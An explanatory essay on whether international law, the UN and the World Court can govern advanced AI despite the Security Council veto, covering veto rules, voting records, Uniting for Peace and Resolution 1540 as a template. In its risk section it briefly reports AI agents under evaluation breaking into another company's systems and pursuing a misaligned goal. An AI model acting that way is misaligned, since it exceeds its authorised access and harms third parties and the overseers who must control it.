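# Can international law, the United Nations and the World Court govern advanced AI despite the Security Council veto?

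## The institutions, the kinds of international law, and what governing AI would require

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. Many of these dealings take place through the United Nations (UN), an organisation of 193 member states founded by a 1945 treaty, the Charter. The three UN bodies that matter most for international law are the Security Council, which can issue orders to every member; the General Assembly, where every member has one vote; and the International Court of Justice in The Hague, commonly called the World Court, which decides legal disputes between states. Since 2023 governments, scientists and AI companies have argued over whether international law and these bodies can also govern advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their expected successors. One reason for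 doubt is that any one of five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the Council's substantive decisions. Another is that no state has to answer a claim in the World Court unless it has consented. China and the United States, which both hold a veto, build nearly all of the leading AI systems.

### Where international law comes from

International law has no world parliament to pass it, so states mostly write the rules that apply to them. The usual list of its sources is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which tells the judges to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, with earlier judgments and the writings of scholars as aids. Crawford's textbook chapter, *The sources of international law*, treats the diffuseness of these sources as a sign of how decentralised international law-making is.

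A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds only the states that join it. An article in E-International Relations traces this rule to a nineteenth-century view of sovereignty, in which a sovereign may limit its own freedom by agreement, but the agreement has no force over outsiders. If the United States and China stayed out of a treaty against training some dangerous kind of AI model, they would have no new obligation even if the other 191 UN members ratified it, and almost every company able to train such a model is based in those two countries.

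Customary international law is what the Statute calls "a general practice accepted as law". A rule becomes custom only if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. Custom can therefore bind a state that never signed anything on the subject. But practice takes time to build up and rarely produces a rule as precise as a limit on a training run. Advanced AI is too new to have produced much custom of its own, so a lawyer looking for customary rules on it has to start from older, more general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care that activities at home do not seriously harm other states.

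Most of what governments have agreed on AI is soft law, that is, political promises without legal force, rather than treaty or custom. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that states' commitments are of this kind and that states have kept the decisive say in AI diplomacy. The declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 is an example. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 62 states signed it, including China, along with the African Union and the European Union. Russia was not invited. The United Kingdom and the United States, both permanent members of the Security Council, declined to sign even though the declaration was not legally binding. Such declarations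 can still matter, since they sometimes supply the wording of a later treaty or help to show what states regard as law.

The principle that states are bound mainly by what they accept has one large qualification. A state that joins the United Nations agrees, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Security Council's future decisions, including any it opposes. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other treaty. No other standing body has such broad legal power over states, which is why it matters so much who can block the Council.

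### What the three UN bodies can do

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten others elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Its strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. To use them, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport or communications, and may turn to military action if it considers those measures inadequate. The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the text would allow the Council to find one in a rogue AI system or a reckless AI programme. A government could not easily object that its software industry is a domestic matter, because Article 2, which keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", makes an exception for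 enforcement under Chapter VII. Short of enforcement, the Council may investigate any situation that might lead to international friction. These powers would make it a formidable regulator on paper, but its orders need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

Unlike the Security Council, the General Assembly includes every UN member and gives none a veto, but very little of what it adopts is binding. It can discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations to states, but it must refer questions of peace and security that require action to the Council. It also controls the UN budget, and it can set up new bodies and ask the World Court for legal advice. Bruun and colleagues record that 167 states voted in favour, 5 against and 5 abstained in a December 2025 Assembly vote on military uses of AI. Russia and the United States voted against. Either could have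 vetoed a substantive decision in the Council, but neither could block the Assembly's decision, which secured only three days of informal talks in Geneva.

The World Court has fifteen judges, no two from the same state, who serve nine-year terms. The Assembly and the Council elect them in separate votes, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, no permanent member of the Council can veto a candidate. *The Court at a Glance* (2023), the Court's own leaflet, describes two functions. The first is to settle disputes that states submit. Only states can be parties, so a state cannot sue OpenAI or Alibaba there and would have to sue the government responsible. A judgment is final, but it binds only the parties and only in that case. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council. The second function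 is to give UN organs and agencies advisory opinions on legal questions. These opinions carry authority but do not bind states. The International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, is a separate institution that tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes.

### What advanced AI is and why its risks cross borders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, is the most capable general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based body with Chinese and foreign contributors, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used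 in training. It also includes AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. Defining the frontier this way makes scientific sense because the frontier moves, but it is awkward to write into a treaty. Inspectors cannot count capability the way they count warheads, and a rule for frontier systems needs either a number that will go out of date or a description that the parties can argue about.

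Misuse is the most familiar risk. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, though it remains hard to judge how much the need for materials still holds people back. In either case, the attacker, the model and the victims may be in three different countries. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the learned parameters that make a model work, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a model after that, so a country that permits a release in effect decides for every other country.

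Loss of control is more contested, and the evidence on it has changed within the year. In February 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote, in an assessment he chaired of research published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents the verdict of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-expert group the General Assembly established in 2025. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one its makers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

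The two assessments disagree less than they appear to, because they define "loss of control" differently. The February text reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The panel applies it when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, which is a lower bar. People did stop the agents this time, and the panel does not predict a severe case. The incident supports the narrower claim that the mechanism exists outside the laboratory and can carry an AI developer's failure into another organisation's computers. The panel adds that such failures could also cross national boundaries, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That is the Security Council's field, and Bengio made the same point to the Council in September 2026, describing, according to Arab News, a threat that none of its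 members could contain alone.

The third risk, concentration of power, involves neither an accident nor a crime. When the panel published its first assessment in July, The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning about people who might "seek to abuse the power that AI could give them". Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the summary of the panel's findings in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. That leaves them poorly placed to protect themselves. All governments have some reason to cooperate against a pandemic or an AI system escaping control, because all of them would lose, but the states best able to prevent a concentration of power are the ones that stand to gain from it.

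### Two states at the frontier

The panel's figures for 2025, quoted in the Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, show that AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, so the two countries accounted for about 88% of the total. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Both measures are rough, since "notable" is a judgement and the list of clusters omits secret ones. But The National also reports that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, the systems that matter most here. Newcomers would find it hard to catch up, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading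 system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly the whole AI frontier, and it would be a far smaller negotiation than climate change requires. If either country stayed out, a large part of the frontier would be left uncovered, and each can veto any attempt by the Security Council to impose rules on it. Their stated positions give limited reason to expect an agreement. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, though Arab News also reported that the two governments had been discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. China has been more willing to sign declarations, but that is weak evidence of what it would accept if an agreement involved inspections.

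### Four tasks

Whatever form it takes, governing advanced AI internationally requires four things: making rules, checking compliance, deciding disputes and enforcing the result.

Rules for AI must specify which systems they cover, what developers and governments may not do with those systems, and which states are bound. A treaty can set this out in detail. The Security Council could do so by decision, while customary international law develops slowly and provides only a general outline.

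Verification means inspections, data exchange and monitoring that let each party check whether the others are keeping to the rules. AI governance has little of this to build on. The World Internet Conference team examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in safety evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for matters such as reporting incidents and near misses. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports the panel's finding that existing safety tools often depend on limited testing data that companies choose to disclose. An international inspectorate would need access that many national regulators do not yet have.

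Disputes would soon arise. One government might accuse another of hosting a forbidden training run, and the second might reply that the model falls below the agreed threshold. Someone would have to decide who is right, perhaps the World Court, a panel of arbitrators, or the executive council of a treaty organisation, which is a small governing body with its own voting rules. Enforcement then means making defiance worse for a government than compliance, whether by imposing sanctions, withdrawing treaty benefits, releasing the other parties from their own restraints or, at the extreme, using force.

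Other lists are longer. Natorski cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that sorted 47 proposals for international AI institutions into seven categories by function, including scientific consensus-building, joint research and the sharing of benefits. These three are worthwhile, but a state can take part in them without giving up anything it wants to do. The four tasks are the ones that constrain a state. Each depends on the others, because a rule is close to a declaration if nobody can check compliance, and a proven violation that has no consequences mostly encourages the other parties to cheat.

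States can negotiate a treaty, set up inspectors under it and take a case to the World Court without the Security Council's permission, so the veto does not block these tasks. The main obstacle to all three is the need for states' consent, which would remain if the veto were abolished. But the Charter gives the Security Council the power to order enforcement against an unwilling state, and a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

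## How the Security Council veto works and how far it can be avoided

The veto comes from Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, although the word "veto" does not appear there. Each Security Council member has one vote, and procedural decisions need any nine of the fifteen. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each of the five permanent members a veto.

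The phrase about concurring votes, read literally, would require all five permanent members to vote in favour, but from its early years the Council has let decisions stand when a permanent member abstained. South Africa, then occupying Namibia, argued before the World Court that a Council request for an advisory opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected this argument in its 1971 Namibia opinion, citing the Council's long and consistent practice. A permanent member can therefore let through a decision it dislikes by abstaining. On 30 October 2026 the Council extended the UN mission in Libya by 13 votes to none, with Russia and Greece abstaining, according to UA.News' *Russia blocks US resolution on Western Sahara*. Russia had warned against a rushed political process in Libya but did not veto the extension.

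Procedural questions include what goes on the agenda and whether to refer a matter to the General Assembly, so neither the United States nor China could keep AI off the agenda by its own vote. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that in September 2026 Russia objected at the start of a meeting to discussing Iran under the chosen agenda item, but the Council still voted on the draft resolution.

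This exemption has a gap, because the five can also veto the decision on whether a question is procedural. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) gives the usual name for this, the "double veto". In May 1948 the Soviet Union used it against a proposal to hear evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, first blocking the claim that the proposal was procedural and then vetoing the proposal. A permanent member could try the same against a Council inquiry into an AI incident. However, the 1948 veto is the last one marked as a preliminary question of this kind in the UN's list of vetoes, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*.

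### When a party to a dispute must abstain

Under Article 27, a permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, the part of the Charter on settling disputes peacefully, so it cannot veto them. The drafters in 1945 thought a state should not judge its own case while the Council was only investigating or recommending terms. They did not extend the rule to Chapter VII, which covers enforcement, because the great powers expected to supply much of the force and would not join an organisation that could use it against them.

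Suppose an AI model trained in the United States spread into Brazilian computer systems and Brazil brought the dispute to the Council. The United States would have to abstain on a Chapter VI draft recommending an inquiry and talks, which would pass with nine other votes. But it could veto a Chapter VII draft ordering the American government to shut the model down.

In practice, even the Chapter VI rule that parties to a dispute must abstain has mostly lapsed. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the non-profit Security Council Report, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and a scholar's count of 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member objected that it should have abstained. The other permanent members may have feared questions about their own votes. The rule is also easy to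 avoid because it covers "disputes" but arguably not "situations", and because many resolutions leave unclear which chapter they fall under.

Pressure to revive the rule is growing, though mostly from outside the Council. At a November 2025 debate on the Council's working methods, nine speakers from states not on the Council, some speaking for larger groups, called for compliance with the rule, but no Council member did. The General Assembly could define a "party to a dispute" in a resolution or ask the World Court for an opinion. If the rule were revived, Brazil would gain something, since a Council recommendation carries more weight than a complaint, but Brazil would still have no means of making the United States comply.

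### One draft, several vote counts

The Security Council could, for example, vote on a draft resolution under Chapter VII ordering a state to halt a training run that other governments consider dangerous.

| In favour | Against | Abstaining | Who withholds support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0 | One permanent member votes against | Fails by veto |
| 14 | 1 | 0 | One elected member votes against | Adopted |
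| 9 | 0 | 6 | All five permanent members and one elected member abstain | Adopted |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | Six elected members vote against | Adopted |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | Seven elected members abstain | Fails for lack of votes |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | One permanent member votes against, six elected members abstain | Fails for lack of votes, so no veto is counted |

A single permanent member often vetoes a draft resolution that the other 14 Council members support. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) lists four defeats by 14 votes to 1 between November 2024 and September 2025. The United States cast three of these vetoes, on the Middle East, and Russia cast the other, on Sudan.

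An order adopted with all five permanent members abstaining would be as legally binding on the target state as a unanimous one. But it would be weak in practice, since none of the states best able to enforce it would have voted for it. Abstention is more likely to matter when one or two of the five have doubts but do not want to be blamed for blocking action. China has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone.

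The elected members can also block a draft. If seven of the ten don't vote for it, it cannot reach nine votes even with the support of all five permanent members. News reports often fail to distinguish between a draft that falls short of nine votes and one that is vetoed. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* described a Russian draft of March 2026 as vetoed, though only four members had voted for it and it would have failed even if the United States had not voted against it.

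### Who uses the veto, and for whom

Russia has cast 158 vetoes (114 of them as the Soviet Union), the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 23 and France 18, for a total of 323. These vetoes defeated 267 proposals, because several members can veto the same one. The UN library lists each veto but gives no totals, so these counts come from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (7 April 2026), with the vetoes reported in September and October added. The overview is published by SCProcedure, a website that updates a standard handbook on the Council.

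The permanent members' use of the veto has changed over time. The Soviet Union cast 51 of its vetoes against applications for UN membership. France and the United Kingdom have not used theirs since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama. Vetoes have become more frequent again. Security Council Report counts 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the preceding 25 years. China has cast all of its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia.

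Permanent members have regularly used the veto to protect themselves and their friends. Britain and France protected themselves over Suez in 1956, as did the Soviet Union over Afghanistan in 1980, the United States over Nicaragua's complaints against it in 1986 and Russia over Ukraine in 2022. The United States has used its veto most often for Israel, and Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them jointly with China. The veto could therefore also protect a dangerous training run outside the United States and China. If an American company trained the model in an allied state, the United States would have much the same reason to veto an order against it.

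The veto can block general rules as well as orders to named states. In 2021 Russia vetoed a draft on climate change and security, whose supporters wanted the Council to take up a newer kind of threat. In April 2024 it vetoed a draft by Japan and the United States on weapons of mass destruction in outer space, which had 13 votes in favour. Russia's own draft on weapons in space won only seven votes the following month, according to SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025). Both sides said they wanted limits on weapons in space, but the Council adopted neither text. An AI safety draft could easily fail in the same way, with the United States and China each proposing a version the other would not accept.

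A veto can also end arrangements that the Council has already approved. On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft that would have wound down the UN's 35-year-old mission in Western Sahara and replaced it with a political mission (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). A Russian draft that simply renewed the mandate then failed, with 3 votes in favour, 1 against and 11 abstentions (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026), and the mandate expired the next day.

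Monitoring is especially vulnerable to the veto. In September 2026 China and Russia vetoed a one-year extension for the experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran, which three European states had restored through a mechanism designed to avoid the veto. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) quotes the British ambassador's reply that the sanctions remained in force, which Russia and China dispute. Russia's veto in March 2024 had already ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. For AI, this is partly a drafting problem. Any one of the five permanent members can end inspections that need a new mandate every year by vetoing the renewal, whereas a member that wants to lift an order with no end date needs the other four to agree.

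### Drafts that never reach a vote

When states abandon a draft resolution because they expect a veto, diplomats call it a hidden or pocket veto, and no list of vetoes includes it. A permanent member may say privately that it will vote against a text, or its position may be so well known that nobody writes one. In other cases the sponsors remove whatever the permanent member dislikes, and the Council adopts a weaker resolution that appears in the statistics as a success.

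Veto threats are hard to measure, according to Security Council Report. A draft usually becomes an official Council document only when its sponsors reasonably expect it to be adopted, so most abandoned texts leave no public record. Explicit threats become known through anecdotes, and implicit ones often remain unknown. Scholars say the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action in places including Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. The report proposes that a think tank or university systematically interview Council members about such threats, though it concedes that their accounts would conflict.

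The absence of any recorded veto on AI is poor evidence that the permanent members would accept AI rules. A government that wanted to restrain American or Chinese training runs would expect a veto before drafting a resolution, so it might never propose one. It might also give up on the Council and act without it. NATO did this in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation because its members expected a Russian and possibly a Chinese veto.

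### The bargain of 1945

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that the five permanent members would have a veto, and made it a condition of creating the UN. Their main argument came from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The League's council had required unanimity, which let any member block action, and the United States had never joined. Confining the veto to the great powers, they argued, would let fewer states block a decision and give the strongest ones a reason to stay.

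Another argument for the veto was that if a majority could order sanctions or military action against a great power, trying to enforce the order might start the kind of conflict the UN existed to prevent. The sponsoring governments said they could not be expected to accept a duty to act on decisions they had disagreed with.

Smaller states replied that the veto violated the Charter's principle of sovereign equality. Some warned that naming the permanent members in the Charter would tie the organisation to the distribution of power in 1945. Others accepted a veto over enforcement but opposed one over the peaceful settlement of disputes. The smaller states gave way after Senator Tom Connally, of the American delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter. He ripped up his own copy to make the point.

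The 1945 argument for the veto is still strong for orders against the two leading AI states. If a majority of the Council could order China to halt a training run and China refused, the majority would have to drop the matter or coerce a nuclear-armed state with one of the world's largest economies. Abolishing the veto would remove the legal obstacle but would not make that choice any easier.

The argument is much weaker for inquiries and monitoring, because publishing an expert report doesn't require anyone to go to war. In these cases the veto mainly lets the government responsible for a risk decide whether others may learn about it. The warning about a fixed list has also partly come true. France, Russia and the United Kingdom can each block a rule on advanced AI although they build few of the leading systems, while affected countries outside the five permanent members can hold only a temporary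 seat.

### Uniting for Peace

The oldest way around the veto dates from the Korean War. The Council could back South Korea in June 1950 because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. After the Soviet delegate returned and the Council deadlocked, the General Assembly adopted resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace. The resolution lets the Assembly take up a matter at once and recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. These measures may include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

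Nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the referral because it is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also act without a referral. Either route can lead to an emergency special session within 24 hours, where a recommendation needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Assembly's December 2025 vote on military AI would have easily met that threshold.

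The Security Council has used the procedure eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly five times, most recently in 1997 over the occupied Palestinian territory. The results have been modest. The Assembly has recommended the use of force only once, when it asked states in February 1951 to assist the UN action in Korea, and scholars disagree over whether it was just endorsing earlier Council decisions. In the Ukraine session it deplored Russia's aggression, but Russia remained in Ukraine. It also recommended a register of the damage, which the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, created in The Hague in May 2023.

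The Assembly may no longer need the Uniting for Peace procedure. The lawyer Larry Johnson, whose work Security Council Report cites, points out that when the procedure was drafted in 1950, the Assembly met for only part of the year and had to keep out of matters before the Council. It now meets throughout the year and regularly takes up the same questions as the Council. In December 2016, after years of vetoes on Syria, the Assembly set up a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there, and it did so without invoking Uniting for Peace.

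This power to create bodies may be the more useful one for AI. After a serious incident, the Assembly could appoint investigators to gather technical records and testimony from victims and cooperative companies, but it could not give them the right to enter a data centre if the host government refused. It could also recommend that governments stop supplying advanced chips to the state responsible. That recommendation would not be binding, and its effect would depend largely on whether the few states that make those chips agreed.

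### Debates and promises

A newer measure is meant to make using the veto embarrassing. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote. Liechtenstein and other states promoted the resolution, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sponsored it. It requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the matter. Permanent members that cast the veto get priority on the list of speakers. They do not have to explain themselves, though all of them have chosen to speak.

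States have followed the procedure. Assembly for Peace's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), a chapter of a United Nations University handbook updated in August 2026, records 14 debates under the rule and six further cases that went to emergency special sessions. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the debate on the September veto over Iran took place on 1 October, the tenth working day.

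None of the 14 debates produced a resolution. Security Council Report finds that the initiative has not reduced use of the veto, although it says the debates have increased openness. The debates might become slightly more effective, since the Assembly has asked its president to add recommendations for action to the summaries. A permanent member that vetoed an AI order would have to hear objections from the rest of the world within two weeks, and other governments would have its reasons on record. This would put some pressure on a government that cares about its reputation as a responsible AI power, but less on one that has publicly rejected international control of AI, as President Trump did before the Assembly in September.

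Other initiatives ask permanent members to limit their own use of the veto. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the five voluntarily refrain from using it in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have backed the proposal. In the same year a group of smaller states launched a code of conduct under which any Council member promises not to vote against "credible" drafts to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. It has the support of 130 member states, including France and the United Kingdom. China, Russia and the United States, the three states that still use the veto, have joined neither initiative.

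The promises also cover only atrocities. Some lawyers argue that international law already forbids vetoes that shield atrocities, and Slovenia's president urged the Assembly in September 2025 to ask the World Court about this. Even if the Court agreed, the argument would rest on bans such as the one on genocide, and a reckless AI training run breaks no rule of that kind.

Governments could write a similar pledge for AI emergencies, but they would have to define an emergency. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada asked permanent members not to use the veto in humanitarian crises unless their "vital state interests" were involved. The United States and China would almost certainly describe their leading AI programmes as a vital interest, so they might claim the same exception. A pledge might have a better chance if it covered only fact-finding after an accident and not Council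 orders.

### Changing the Charter

Only an amendment to the UN Charter could abolish the veto or exempt AI from it. Article 108 requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, currently 129 states, including all five permanent members. Each permanent member can therefore block such an amendment by not ratifying it, and can do so without openly refusing, by leaving it pending in the national legislature.

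The UN Charter can be amended when the five permanent members do not see the change as a threat. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen and raise the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. All five permanent members ratified the amendment, which took effect in 1965 and left the veto unchanged.

The General Assembly's current negotiations on Security Council reform began in 2009. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments promised to intensify their efforts to agree on the future of the veto, including limits on its scope and use. Proposals range from abolishing the veto to extending it to new permanent members. Security Council Report judged in March 2026 that a Charter amendment on the veto was unlikely in the near to medium term. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations still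 reported steady calls for reform in *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* and said that growing use of the veto hampers the Security Council.

Some proposed reforms would make AI rules harder to adopt. If new permanent members also received a veto, more governments could block an order on AI, and the United States and China would keep their vetoes. States that want a permanent seat still have good reason to object that the Council reflects the power relations of 1945.

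## What the Security Council has done about dangerous technology when it could act

When no permanent member has objected, the Security Council has made law on weapons technology for every UN member faster than states negotiate treaties. Its record on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is the closest guide to what it might do about advanced AI. In 2004 it passed a general law to keep such weapons from terrorists. It also imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran with the support of all five permanent members, but later lost that support in both cases.

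### From a finding to a customs officer

Suppose a criminal group in a small state ran a data centre that built AI tools for attacking foreign power grids, and the government refused to close it. The Council would first have to find, under Article 39 of the Charter, that the situation threatened the peace. It could then use Article 41, which covers measures short of force, to order all UN members to stop selling the state advanced chips and to freeze the group's money.

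The Council has little precedent for such a case. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* calls the meaning of Article 39 for AI underdeveloped. The drafters designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors and conduct attributable to them, but AI-enabled attacks may not be traceable to anyone. In the power-grid example, governments would want to know who controlled the servers before voting to cut off a country's chips.

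After imposing sanctions, the Council usually sets up a committee of its 15 members to keep the lists of banned goods, companies and people and to grant exemptions, though the Charter does not describe this procedure. These committees work by consensus, so any member, elected or permanent, can hold up a decision.

Most committees also rely on a panel of experts, a small team that investigates and reports violations. The secretary-general appointed the eight members of the North Korea panel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. A panel cannot search a ship or open a bank's records without a government's permission. The UN Security Council (2015) draft to renew the Iran panel urged all states to supply whatever information they had. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2224 (2015)* extended that panel only until 9 July 2016, so the Council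 would soon have to vote on it again.

Governments then have to carry out the Council's orders, since the UN has no customs officers or bank inspectors. They must change their export rules, instruct their banks and prosecute smugglers. For AI chips, most of this work would fall on the few states that make them and on the trading hubs that resell them. A single hub that neglected its checks could undo much of the orders' effect.

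### Laws for every state

Sanctions traditionally target a named country or group. But 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny terrorists refuge. Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only a handful of states had ratified by then. The Council in effect imposed parts of the treaty on everyone else, with no end date.

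The Security Council used the same method for weapons of mass destruction in April 2004. *Resolution 1540 (2004)* opens by declaring that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is itself a threat to international peace and security. The Council did not need to name an offending state or wait for an attack. An AI resolution could likewise open by finding that a class of AI-enabled weapons is a threat wherever it appears.

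Resolution 1540 has three main duties:

- States must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transport or use these weapons or their means of delivery.
- States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do any of this, especially for terrorist purposes, or to attempt, assist or finance it.
- States must control the weapons and related materials at home. They have to account for such items, guard them, police their borders and regulate exports, including the financing and transport of exports and the identity of end users.

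The Council "decides" that states shall do these things, which makes the duties binding, but it only "calls upon" them to report on their progress and to draw up lists of controlled goods. The resolution also leaves each government to choose "appropriate" and "effective" measures without defining either word. A government can therefore pass a weak law, rarely enforce it and still claim to have complied.

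A committee of all 15 Council members oversees the resolution. The committee was set up for no more than two years, but the Council has kept extending it, most recently until November 2032. It has no inspectors and works mainly from what governments tell it. Most UN members have filed at least one report, and the committee keeps a table of the laws and controls it has found in each state. These tables can show that a country has no export law for biological materials, but not whether its border guards would recognise a shipment or how many plots the resolution has prevented. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a legal briefing written five months after the vote, predicted that the resolution's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive states could get it implemented worldwide. It also pointed out that the resolution does not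 authorise force.

Many governments objected more to who had written the duties than to the duties themselves. *Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes how an American draft circulated among the five permanent members for months before the ten elected members or the public could debate it. Pakistan, then an elected member, and India, which was outside the Council, argued that the Council should not legislate for the world. The five permanent members also had nuclear weapons, and the duties they wrote did not restrict those arsenals.

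Defenders of the resolution can point to Article 25, which obliges states to carry out Council decisions. All 15 Council members, including Pakistan, voted for the resolution. The Council also specified that it does not alter rights and obligations under the main weapons treaties. A treaty would have bound only the states that joined it, leaving gaps in the other states that terrorists might look for.

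These arguments are a fairly good answer to the charge of illegality but a weaker one to the complaint about fairness, because a state's duty to obey the Council gives it no say in what the Council decides. For AI the complaint would be stronger, since most countries would have to enforce rules drafted mainly by the United States and China on an industry based mainly in those two countries.

### What an AI version could cover

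Resolution 1540 already applies to some misuse of AI, since it covers biological weapons whether a terrorist designs the pathogen with help from a chatbot or a textbook. It also covers "unmanned systems" specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which would include an autonomous drone built to spray a nerve agent.

Resolution 1540's definition of "related materials" might include AI models. It covers technology that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a relevant international arrangement or a national control list includes that technology. A government that put certain biological design models on its control list would have a good case that the resolution requires it to secure them and regulate their export. But a government that left them off would break no clear rule.

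In a new resolution, the Council could require states to outlaw the use of AI by private groups to attack hospitals, power grids or other essential systems, none of which Resolution 1540 mentions. It could extend the duty to guard dangerous materials to the weights of the most capable models, which developers would have to protect against theft. Export controls might cover advanced chips, and cloud companies might have to check who is renting large amounts of computing power. Each of these duties has a counterpart in the 2004 text.

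Published weights would be the hardest part of a duty to secure AI models, because securing a model makes little sense once anyone can download it. Companies in both China and the United States publish weights, and the two governments might accept a duty to prevent theft but refuse any limit on deliberate release. Terrorists would then still have a legal way to obtain the same capability.

Such a law would constrain the permanent members much less than other states. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". An army laboratory is clearly outside that definition, and so, probably, is a company building a military system under a government contract. The status of a commercial developer that merely complies with local law is less certain, but its government would decide how to treat it. If an AI resolution used the same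 definition, the United States and China could police amateurs and criminals while continuing their own military programmes.

The permanent members would also have less to fear from a finding of non-compliance. The Council could threaten a small state with sanctions for failing to control a chip-smuggling network, but it could threaten the United States only if the United States voted in favour or abstained. Small states would also bear compliance costs that the permanent members would hardly notice. The Council recognised this problem in 2004, when it invited, but did not require, states with the means to help those that lacked the laws, experience or money to comply.

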